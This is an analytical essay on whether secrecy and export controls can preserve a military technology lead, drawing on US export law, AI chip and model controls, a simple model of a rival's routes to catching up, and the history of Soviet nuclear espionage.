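# Can Secrecy and Export Controls Preserve a Military Technology Lead? Aircraft, Satellites and AI

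## A technological lead and the tools for protecting it

A state has a technological lead when it reaches a military capability before a rival does, and the length of the lead is the time the rival takes to catch up. Governments with a lead usually try to keep it by keeping know-how secret, requiring licences for exports, and limiting who may use what their laboratories and companies have built. Together, these measures can be called "denial". The United States wrote this aim into law in 2018, when Congress listed preserving "the qualitative military superiority of the United States" among its purposes in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for export control and the statement of policy that follows them. According to the historians Krige and Daniels, American policy in the 1970s came to have a more exact target, a lead of at least one generation in militarily significant goods and know-how.

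Leads also last for reasons other than denial. The leader may spend more on research, or the rival may have too few engineers or little interest in the weapon. The dates when each side built a weapon can show that a lead lasted, but showing that controls made it last also requires an estimate of how fast the rival would have advanced without them.

### Measuring a lead

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to measure a lead in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability the rival has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the rival will need to reach today's frontier, the best capability anyone has. If L(t) and R(t) are the leader's and the rival's capabilities at time t, the backward gap b satisfies L(t − b) = R(t), and the forward gap f satisfies R(t + f) = L(t).

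The two gaps are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some scale and gains 2 points a month, while the rival scores 90 and gains 1. The leader passed 90 five months ago, so the backward gap, b, is five months. The rival needs ten months to reach 100, so the forward gap, f, is ten months. If the rival gained 4 points a month instead, f would drop to two and a half months and b would still be five. The backward gap is already on record, while the forward gap has to be forecast. The forward gap is the one that matters for denial, because a control that starts today cannot change how far behind the rival already is.

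In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. To estimate the backward gap, scaling01 used the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into a single scale and adjusts for each test's difficulty. Kimi-K3 scored between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, whose release dates give a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward gap, scaling01 took Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April 2026, as the frontier and extended the trend lines of two Chinese developers. Moonshot would reach that level on 23 December 2026 and Z AI on 31 December, 8.6 and 8.8 months after the launch.

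Those last figures count from April. The remaining wait is between five and six months if counted from Kimi-K3's appearance in July. Anthropic's own staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, and counting from then would add six weeks to the April figures. The estimates also depend on trends holding steady, and the 90% range for Z AI runs from 6.6 to 12.5 months. The choice of test matters even more. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, the backward gap for the same model shrinks to between 1.2 and 1.6 months.

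### Enabling technology and dual use

Controls usually cover both finished weapons and enabling technologies, which are the components, machines, materials or methods needed to build them. One example is the turbine blade in a fighter engine, which spins just behind the combustion chamber in gas hotter than the melting point of its own metal. A state that can design an airframe but cannot make such blades cannot build its own modern fighter engine. The know-how for this part of the engine is called "hot section technology". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), exporters need a licence to send it anywhere except Canada.

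The AI counterpart is the high-performance chip on which developers train and run their models. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a think-tank survey of export-control law, identifies the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make cutting-edge AI chips.

Both examples are also dual-use, which in American law means that an item has civilian applications as well as military, terrorist or law-enforcement ones. Turbine blades are used in airliners as well as military aircraft, and the chips that train a customer-service chatbot can also train a model for a military planner. Krige and Daniels point out that facial recognition is used in China both for grocery shopping and for surveillance of the Uighur minority.

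Denying rivals dual-use technology is expensive because the firms that supply the armed forces often depend on civilian sales. William Reinsch, then a senior Commerce Department official, argued in 1999 that a second-class commercial satellite industry would mean a second-class military one. In the 2018 statute, Congress told the government to protect military superiority, but also to weigh the economic cost first and keep American firms competitive in world markets.

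### Secrecy, licences and use without possession

| Tool | What it holds back | Who goes without | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information | Everyone without a clearance and a need to know, fellow citizens included | The design of a stealth coating |
| Export control | Goods, software and know-how | Foreign countries, companies and persons without a licence | Turbine-blade technology |
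| Restricted access | Possession, and sometimes use as well | Admitted users get the service only; others get nothing | An AI model that answers over the internet |

Of the tools for protecting a lead, classification restricts the most people but covers the narrowest range of subjects. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorised official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". To see classified information, a person must be officially found eligible, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. For exceptionally vulnerable information, a few senior officials can set up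 special access programmes, which admit a small number of people.

The order forbids officials to classify basic research that has no clear bearing on national security, or to classify anything in order to restrain competition. It does not cover what a private company discovers with its own money unless the government acquires the discovery or gains control of it. Information can stay classified after it leaks, so a classification stamp on a document is not evidence that a rival lacks the contents.

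Restricted access lets outsiders use a technology without possessing it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about one of Anthropic's models, describes how a user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer without ever seeing the model's inner workings. Renting time on chips in someone else's data centre works similarly. The owner can end the service at any moment, whereas a seller cannot cut off the use of a chip that has already left the country. But a rival who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model on them, a practice known as distillation.

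### The American licensing rules

The United States has two main export licensing systems. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons and military services on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods and some less sensitive military items.

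ITAR is stricter than the EAR. Nearly everything on the munitions list needs a licence, whoever the buyer is. If a foreign manufacturer builds a single ITAR component into its product, the State Department must approve even transfers of that product between NATO members. Under the EAR, the need for a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the intended use, and most goods need no licence. The Congressional Research Service reports that exports needing an EAR licence made up 0.4% of all US exports in 2019. BIS approved about 85% of nearly 33,000 applications for tangible goods that year and denied about 1%. Exporters often know which customers BIS would refuse and don't apply, so the denial rate is a poor measure of how much trade the rules prevent.

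The EAR now get their legal authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The previous statute expired for good in 2001, and for 17 years presidents used emergency powers to keep the rules in force. The 2018 act has no expiry date. It also requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that need control, and BIS put AI on its list of candidates.

A deemed export is a release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. If an engine company invites a Chinese engineer on a work visa to a briefing on controlled turbine technology, the law treats the company as having exported that technology to China. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and high-technology research institutions among the typical licence holders, and says that citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons are exempt from the rule. According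 to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR consider a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while ITAR counts every country where the person has held either. Chinese nationals accounted for about 44% of the deemed-export licences that BIS reviewed in 2019. The controls extend to people because of tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers gain by practice and that documents do not convey. Krige and Daniels trace attempts to control such know-how back to the 1940s.

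The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad. If a foreign factory makes something directly from American technology or software, or with equipment derived from them, the US government can in some cases require a licence. In December 2024 BIS applied the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin integrated circuit, and it counted chips made on American machines as American, a definition that CSIS reads as covering effectively every chip in the world.

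The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and individuals to whom nobody may send specified items without a licence. BIS first published it in 1997 to expose buyers who were diverting goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The list had 1,644 entities in the 2020 fiscal year. By September 2025 it and a companion list of military end users had nearly 3,500 parties between them, according to Skadden's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions to Entities 50% Owned by Parties* (2025). That month BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, to stop them from using unlisted subsidiaries to avoid the controls. It later suspended the extension. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) counted 143 additions to the Entity List in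 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

BIS can also act privately by sending one company or university an "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain transactions now need a licence (BIS 2024). The letter binds only its recipient, whereas the Entity List binds everyone who deals in goods subject to the EAR. BIS has used such letters more often in recent years, Miller & Chevalier report, partly because they are fast. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

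These instruments do little good if the rival can buy the same thing elsewhere. Since 1969 Congress has required officials to consider "foreign availability," meaning whether a non-American source offers goods of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Cooperation among suppliers is the obvious remedy, but it is weak at present. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser successor to the Cold War embargo committee CoCom, has 42 members, including Russia. It works by consensus, and adding an item can take up to three years, according to CSIS. Most American allies can control chips and chipmaking machines on their own authority but have no real equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule.

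### From chips to a working AI model

Developers train AI models on thousands of chips, which they install in data centres or rent from companies that own them. A model is a vast network of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. To set the weights, software feeds the network text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as programming, where software can check the answers. Anyone who has the resulting file of weights, knows the network's layout and has enough chips can run the model. Ordinary users of a closed model have none of these and only send it prompts.

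A government can cut access at any of these stages, and American law treats them unevenly. Chips above set levels of performance need a licence for export to China. Rented computing power long fell outside the controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites BIS's earlier advice that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything. A new rule changed that on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the requirement can also cover chips already in place if the data centre later takes on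 such customers.

The Biden administration put certain model weights on the control list in January 2025, and a November 2026 rule removed them. The law is least settled on the use of a finished model. The Export Administration Regulations control the "release" of technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as a release.

A breach harms the leader more at some stages than at others. Someone who obtains a turbine blade still has to learn how to cast one, and someone who smuggles a chip gains only that chip. Anyone who steals an AI model's weights, however, has the finished model and can copy it at almost no cost.

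## The argument for denial, premise by premise

Officials give much the same reasons for withholding a turbine blade as for withholding an AI chip. An advanced weapon depends on a few things that are hard to make. If the leader and its allies keep those things to themselves, the rival must do without the weapon or spend years catching up, and the leader can use those years to get further ahead. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

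1. The capability depends on a small number of inputs.
2. The leader and its allies control those inputs.
3. Leaks are slower than the leader's own progress.
4. The rival cannot soon build the inputs itself or find a substitute.
5. Denial costs the leader less than it costs the rival.
6. A technical lead becomes a military one.

How long a lead can last depends on premises 1 to 4. Premise 5 is about what a government gives up to keep the lead, and premise 6 is about how useful the lead would be in a war. A government can be right about the first four premises and still be wrong to impose the controls, if it gives up too much or the lead would be of little use in a war.

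### Know-how rather than products

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), or the Bucy Report, is the most thorough official statement of the argument. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led the Pentagon task force that wrote it. The task force had panels on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. Executives of Lockheed, Northrop, Boeing and General Dynamics sat on the airframe panel, and executives of General Electric and Pratt & Whitney sat on the engine panel, so the report also records how the companies that built America's military aircraft and engines thought the country should stay ahead. These companies had a stake in the report's conclusions, because the task force wanted to free many products from control.

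All four panels concluded that the government should control know-how before anything else. By know-how they meant detailed knowledge of how to design and manufacture a product, which engineers acquire slowly and at great expense. A country that learns to make jet engines, instead of only buying them, can go on to make better ones, and the seller cannot take that knowledge back.

The panels ranked 17 ways a company can pass technology to a foreign customer. They put turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, at the top, followed by licences that come with extensive teaching. Plain product sales, brochures and trade exhibits came at the bottom. The panels found that taking a product apart rarely shows an engineer how its maker designs and builds it today. They still thought it worth controlling products with a direct military use and "keystone" equipment, the single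 special machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. Keystone equipment is the clearest case of premise 1, because a rival without it may be unable to make the part even if it owns every other machine in the factory.

The Defense Science Board's task force described lead time as extremely perishable. A lagging country benefits from the general spread of knowledge as well as its own work, while the leader has only its own work, so the gap narrows even if nobody transfers anything. Where both countries were improving the same technology in small steps, the task force therefore advised officials to compare what the rival would gain from a sale with what it would soon achieve anyway, and to release older know-how. Where the United States had made a conceptual break, officials should withhold every key element of it. The task force thought that controls worked best on fast-changing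 technologies and that vigorous research was equally important to the lead.

The task force was more worried about premise 2. The Pentagon could protect classified weapons fairly well, since few people worked on them and it knew who they were. Allies were harder to supervise. Strategic technology had reached communist countries through exceptions that CoCom approved, loose readings of its lists and perhaps deliberate violations. The task force proposed to stop sharing know-how with any member that passed it on. It also had little confidence in buyers' promises to use machines only for civilian work.

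### "As large of a lead as possible"

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that earlier policy had followed a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

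Under a sliding scale, the leader can sell an old generation of technology without losing its lead once it brings out a new one. An instruction to maximise the lead doesn't set a point at which older technology can be released, so officials have no obvious reason to take anything off the list.

Sullivan also defended several of the premises. On premise 1, he expected about a fifth of technologies to decide about four-fifths of the country's success, and he singled out computing, biotechnology and clean energy. On premise 2, he relied on allies. On premise 5, he said Western controls had forced Russia's army to put dishwasher chips into its equipment. That example also counts against premise 4, because the chips were a substitute, if a poor one. Denial was only one of four parts of his strategy, along with investment in research and industry, the recruitment of scientists from abroad, and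 alliances.

The cost to the leader is harder to establish than the cost to the rival. In 1987 a committee under General Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, questioned Pentagon estimates that export controls had saved billions of dollars in defence spending. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the committee thought strict controls could benefit security only in the "shrinking number of cases" where no other country had the technology. On this view premise 5 depends on premise 2, because only the leader bears a cost when other countries can supply the technology.

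The best support for premise 6 comes from air and space. The political scientist Barry Posen argued that technological superiority gives the United States command of the "commons" (the sea, the air and space), and Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) start from his argument in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. But a better weapon does not guarantee a better result, because a rival may make up for quality with numbers. 19FortyFive's *China’s J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don’t Have To Beat The F-22* (2026) argues that China is building enough stealth fighters to get by with inferior ones. A rival can also attack an expensive weapon with a cheap one. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), the interviewer compared a $13 billion aircraft carrier with anti-ship missiles that cost little more than $1 million at most. Mauro Gilli replied that China is building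 its own carriers, fighters and submarines, which would be a waste of money if missiles were enough.

A military lead also depends on who can use the weapon. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, summarised in a *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, explains the spread of major military innovations by whether states have the money and organisational capital to adopt them. A state short of either, whether the leader or a rival, may gain little from a technology it already has.

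### A model of the lead

A simple model ties premises 1 to 4 together. A rival has several routes to a capability: it can buy, steal, copy, build alone or use a substitute. For each route, count the months from the day the leader first has the capability to the day the rival has it in working use. The count includes absorption, the work of turning acquired goods or designs into production. A sensible rival takes the quickest route still open, so

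lead = min(buying, stealing, copying, building alone, substituting).

As a made-up example, suppose buying a technology takes 18 months, stealing it takes 42, building it alone takes 72, and the other routes take even longer.

| What the leader blocks | Rival's quickest route | Lead | Gain over no controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Buying | 18 months | – |
| Theft only | Buying | 18 months | 0 |
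| Purchases only | Stealing | 42 months | 24 months |
| Purchases and theft | Building alone | 72 months | 54 months |

Blocking a rival's fastest route to a technology delays the rival only by the difference in time between that route and the next fastest. Building the technology alone takes 54 months longer than buying it, but blocking purchases adds only 24 months to the lead because the rival can still steal it. Blocking theft as well adds another 30 months. If the rival can still buy the technology openly, even perfect protection against spies does not lengthen the lead.

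A control that only slows a route works the same way. If having to smuggle raises the time it takes to buy from 18 months to 30, the lead grows by 12 months. If it raises the time to 60 months, the lead grows by only 24, because stealing takes 42. A good substitute reduces the gain from controls further. If the rival could make do with a substitute after 36 months, blocking purchases would gain 18 months instead of 24, and blocking theft as well would add nothing.

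The model doesn't account for a rival combining routes or for changes in how long each route takes. A rival may steal the design, buy one machine and build the rest, and so get the technology sooner than by any single route. A ban may also persuade it to spend more at home, which could shorten the time it needs to build alone. If a ban on purchases cut that time from 72 months to 50, blocking theft would add 8 months instead of 30.

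Premise 3 concerns the leader's next generation of the technology. If the leader is 42 months ahead and introduces a new generation every 30 months, the rival is always at least one generation behind. If a new generation appears only every 60 months, the rival catches up after 42 months and the two sides are level for the next 18. A lead that is too short in a slow-moving field can therefore be ample in a fast-moving one, which fits the Bucy Report's advice to concentrate on fast-changing technology.

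### When the leader slows itself down

Denial can slow the leader too. Companies that lose foreign customers have less to spend on research, and engineers who are not allowed to discuss their work with colleagues repeat each other's mistakes. How much this matters depends on how the rival is catching up.

With the same invented numbers, the leader gets a new capability in month 24 and a rival that builds alone gets it in month 96, so the lead is 72 months. If the leader's controls delay its own research by a year, it finishes in month 36, the rival still finishes in month 96, and the lead shrinks to 60 months.

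A rival that relies on theft has to wait until there is something to steal, so a one-year delay to the leader also delays the rival by a year. The leader would get the capability in month 36 instead of month 24, and the rival in month 78 instead of month 66, which keeps the lead at 42 months. This holds only for delays of up to 30 months. With a 30-month delay, the leader would finish in month 54 and theft would give the rival the capability in month 96, when it would have succeeded alone. Any further delay would shorten the lead by the same amount.

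This creates a trade-off for secrecy. If the leader stops a rival from buying or stealing the technology, the rival has to build it alone. Each month that the leader's own security rules delay its work then shortens its lead by a month.

### Complexity as a rival explanation

Gilli and Gilli offer a different reason for long leads, arguing that weapons have become too complex to copy easily. Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they copy what works, skip the failed experiments and spend less. Gilli and Gilli argue that this was true around 1900 but has since become much less so. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. As the number of parts grows, the number of ways they can interfere with one another grows much faster.

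They argue that copying is worthwhile if the imitator has the laboratories, machines and trained people to use foreign know-how, which they call absorptive capacity, and if that know-how is transferable. The growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet. Early car and aircraft makers could use the machine tools and skills of neighbouring industries, whereas a modern weapons plant needs equipment and experience that civilian firms do not have. Much of the necessary knowledge is now tacit and spread over thousands of people, so a defector can bring only a small part of it.

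The paper compares China's effort to match American stealth fighters with Germany's effort to copy HMS Dreadnought, the battleship Britain commissioned in 1906, which made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had halted research on turbines and long-range guns, but it still copied the new type within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German gunnery was nearly as accurate as British, with 2.3% of shells hitting their targets against 2.45%. China, by contrast, was still struggling to match American stealth fighters after some twenty years, despite extensive espionage. The paper argues that China cannot catch up at a fraction of the original cost and time, though it does not claim that China must fail.

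In the route model, complexity lengthens the time needed to absorb a technology. If it raises the time for stealing from 42 months to 66 without changing the times for the other routes, then blocking theft, once purchases are blocked, adds 6 months of delay instead of 30. Mauro Gilli made a similar point to Gady. He said that having stolen designs is much better than not having them, but that people have exaggerated how much they help, since the designs may be out of date or leave out how the maker put the parts together.

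However, the same change makes a ban on purchases more valuable. If the seller's engineers teach the buyer, buying may still take 18 months, so closing that route now gains 48 months instead of 24. The Defense Science Board and Gilli and Gilli both found that know-how is hard to acquire without help from the people who have it. They drew different but compatible conclusions. The task force concluded that the government must forbid the help, and the Gillis concluded that theft is less of a threat than it looks.

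Robert Farley, a scholar of military affairs writing in The Diplomat, objected that the article ignores legal barriers. Export controls stop companies and third countries from sharing technology voluntarily, and intellectual property law may deny China parts of the industrial base it would need. If so, denial explains some of the difficulty that seems to come from complexity. Farley also questioned the comparison between the Dreadnought and stealth, because the Dreadnought rearranged existing technology while stealth required new research. A fairer modern parallel would be precision-guided munitions, which China seems to have mastered more easily. Many weapons that worry governments, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, are within reach of many industrial countries.

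The Gillis, in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), answered that stealth had spread remarkably slowly even though its scientific principles had been public for decades. That is a good reply to the view that publication is enough for imitation, but it does not address Farley's point about export controls, because the controls never restricted published physics.

The article criticised several scholars, including Horowitz, who had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and had warned that closer ties with civilian industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable". He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded later in 2019 in *Correspondence*, an exchange with the Gillis in *International Security*. The theory in his earlier book, unlike the Gillis' argument, treats organisational change as the main obstacle. If hardware is easy to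 copy but organisations are hard to change, a rival could close the technological gap quickly and remain militarily behind, and controls on hardware would protect the wrong thing.

### Telling the explanations apart

A lead that survives doesn't favor either explanation, because both predict it. The same problem arises with the Cold War. The United States stayed ahead of the Soviet Union, but *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of CoCom, concludes that the embargo's contribution is hard to separate from the weakness of the Soviet economy, which absorbed foreign technology badly.

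One way to judge how a rival would have done without controls is to look at cases where nobody imposed any. Gilli and Gilli point out that Google and Microsoft struggled to match Apple's phones and tablets. Japan had decades of American help with weapons production, yet it built a fighter that was no better than the American model it was based on and cost at least twice as much. If an ally with access to a technology lags almost as far behind as a rival without it, the main cause of the lag is probably the difficulty of building the technology.

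Comparing controlled with uncontrolled technologies can exaggerate the effect of controls. Governments tend to control what is hardest to make, so a rival would lag further behind in controlled technologies even if the controls did nothing. The timing of controls can also make them look less effective than they are, because a government often tightens its rules in response to a rival's gains. If the rival then keeps gaining, the rules seem to have failed.

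The evidence is more convincing when a rival lacks only one thing and then gets it. The Soviet Union learned how to make the US Navy's quiet submarine propellers with the help of John Walker's spy ring, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them. Gilli and Gilli cite this as proof that stolen information is not sufficient. The case also supports export controls, because CoCom's rules barred the sale of suitable machines. The Japanese firm Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold advanced milling machinery to the Soviet Union anyway, and in 1987 American analysts discovered far more advanced propellers on Soviet submarines, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. If the machines made the difference, they were the "keystone", in the Bucy Report's term, and the export control had been holding the Soviet Union back until the two companies broke it.

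Such a case still doesn't show how many months blocking the sale would have delayed the Soviet Union. That depends on how soon Soviet engineers could have built an adequate machine themselves, and they had no reason to try after the sale.

### A permanent lead and bought time

As long as a rival has one workable route to a capability, the leader will eventually lose its lead in that capability, and denial can only delay the loss. To stay ahead permanently, the leader would have to keep developing new capabilities, each before the rival caught up with the last. Denial can make this easier by giving the leader more time to develop the next capability, but it cannot produce that capability.

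American officials have not always kept the two aims apart. Sullivan later wrote that, through decades of policy towards China, Washington had assumed its lead was durable, "perhaps even self-sustaining". *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes the historian Chris Miller, who thinks that export controls, however well they work, can do no more than "throw sand in the gears" while China tries to catch up.

The premises are easier to defend if the leader only wants to gain time. Premise 4 then has to hold for a few years rather than indefinitely, and premise 2 can hold even if an ally will eventually drop out. But the leader needs a use for the time, such as fielding the next generation of the weapon or finding a defence against the current one. Otherwise, blocking purchases in the example only means that the rival gets the same weapon 24 months later, and the ban may also have helped the rival to build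 a domestic industry.

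## What secrecy protects: the case of nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the most heavily classified technology, which makes it a hard test of premise 3, that leaks are slower than the leader's own progress. Secrecy about a weapon can cover four things: the fact that it is possible, the principle behind it, the design of a particular model, and the tacit knowledge of how to make it. For the bomb, these got out at very different speeds.

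### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the category "restricted data" its present form. Data in this category are classified automatically, even if they originate outside government, whereas ordinary classification requires an official's decision and covers only government information. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, data leave the category only when the government determines that it can publish them "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

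Because the definition covers "all data", many lawyers and officials read it as making nuclear information "born secret". On this reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home from public textbooks has produced restricted data as soon as they think of it, and may not publish it. The reasoning was that some information could be too dangerous to leave unclassified while an official evaluated it. In 2006 the Department of Energy acknowledged that the doctrine had caused a "great deal of controversy", according to the encyclopedia entry *Born secret*. Proposals to classify AI research raise the same question of whether the state can make private work secret.

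### The Soviet copy

It was never a secret that a bomb might be possible. Scientists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, before the war, and the news spread quickly among physicists. The secret was that Britain and the United States thought a bomb worth building. Soviet intelligence learned this in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project to run the bomb programme, according to the Energy Department history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995). The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official.

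Secrecy meant to protect American nuclear research revealed its existence to the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov. Without help from a spy, he noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

Hiroshima removed any remaining doubt that an atomic bomb could be built. The sociologist MacKenzie (1996) argues in *Knowing Machines* that this was partly why the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme in 1945. That year the US government also published the Smyth Report, an official account of its bomb project, which disclosed that both uranium-235 and plutonium worked. Later programmes could therefore concentrate on one of them. By 1946 a high-school physics teacher had reportedly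 used the Smyth Report to calculate the size of the bomb.

The design of the plutonium bomb leaked to the Soviet Union before the Americans had tested it. A fission bomb has to bring its nuclear material together very quickly. The simpler method is to fire one piece into another, as in a gun, but this does not work with reactor-made plutonium, which would start its chain reaction too early and fizzle. Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, turned to implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. In June 1945, a month before the first test, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the laboratory's British team, gave a Soviet courier a description and detailed diagram of the implosion bomb. Two other spies at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also passed on information, and none of the three knew about the others.

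The Soviet Union tested a nearly identical bomb on 29 August 1949, about 49 months after the American test. According to the Energy Department history, espionage probably saved the Soviets at least 12 to 18 months. The historian David Holloway gives a looser estimate of months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

In the route model, stealing took about 49 months and building alone would have taken at least 61 to 67. Perfect protection against spies would therefore have delayed the Soviet test until between August 1950 and February 1951, or somewhat later. The United States did not test its next-generation weapon, the hydrogen bomb, until November 1952. For more than three years after the actual Soviet test, both sides had fission bombs and neither had anything better, though the United States had many more of them. Premise 3 failed, and on the Energy Department's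 minimum estimate it would have failed even without spies.

The Soviet team learned from stolen papers which approaches to skip, but it still took four years to copy the bomb from a diagram because it had to do the work on the approach that remained. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, told a party official that espionage had allowed his scientists to bypass many very labour-intensive phases of the work. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, later recalled that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the volume of experiments, because his team had to repeat all the American calculations and tests. Khariton had an interest in defending his team's achievement, whereas Kurchatov was writing privately and at the time, but the two accounts are compatible.

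Fuchs also could not supply materials or factories. The Soviet Union was short of uranium and had to create an atomic industry, with its own equipment and trained staff. When Khariton asked for 70 people for his design centre, an official questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Casting large blocks of uniform explosive and detonating them simultaneously was especially hard, and the project had to bring in two senior engineers to take charge of such work.

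### Five hydrogen bombs and a magazine article

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to ignite fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb alone. Five states had tested a hydrogen bomb by 1968. The dates in the table come from MacKenzie.

| State | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between them | Years behind the US hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
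| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 | 4 | 1 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 | 5 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 | 15 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 | 16 |

The length of the Soviet lag depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The 1953 Soviet device had a cruder, layered design. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb, the kind the Americans had used, until 1955, which makes the lag three years by that standard.

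American secrecy applied to all four countries that followed the United States, yet their lags ranged from one year to sixteen, so secrecy can't explain most of the difference. China went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb in less than half the time the United States took. France had a fission bomb four years before China but took longer to get a hydrogen bomb, and got it after China did. How urgently a government wanted the weapon and how much it was prepared to spend probably mattered more than how well the Americans kept their secrets.

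The US government was still guarding the design of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, when the journalist Howard Morland wrote "The H-bomb secret" for *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine. The article presented his conjecture, based on open sources, about how the bomb's two stages work. The Department of Energy sued to stop it, arguing that it contained restricted data, and a federal judge blocked publication for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

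The lawsuit spread the secret further than the article could have alone. It drew attention to Morland's guesses and in effect confirmed some of them. The American Civil Liberties Union took up the case, and a student working for it found a 1956 weapons report with detailed design information on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library. Someone had declassified the report by mistake. By the late 1980s, an illustrated coffee-table book discussed bomb design in detail.

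The case is good evidence that a determined outsider can reconstruct a principle, but the information came out 27 years after the first test, when five governments had already worked it out for themselves. An earlier government test bears more directly on whether secrecy stops new states from acquiring nuclear weapons. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts, but they did not have to build it.

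### Knowledge that documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examine the gap between a design and a working bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that designing a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to steal. This knowledge can also be lost. If a country stopped designing weapons and its designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the craft, even if it had all the files.

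Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the job. Most of the physics was known by early 1943, and the theorist Eugene Wigner thought that assembling a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and most of the hardest problems had been in engineering.

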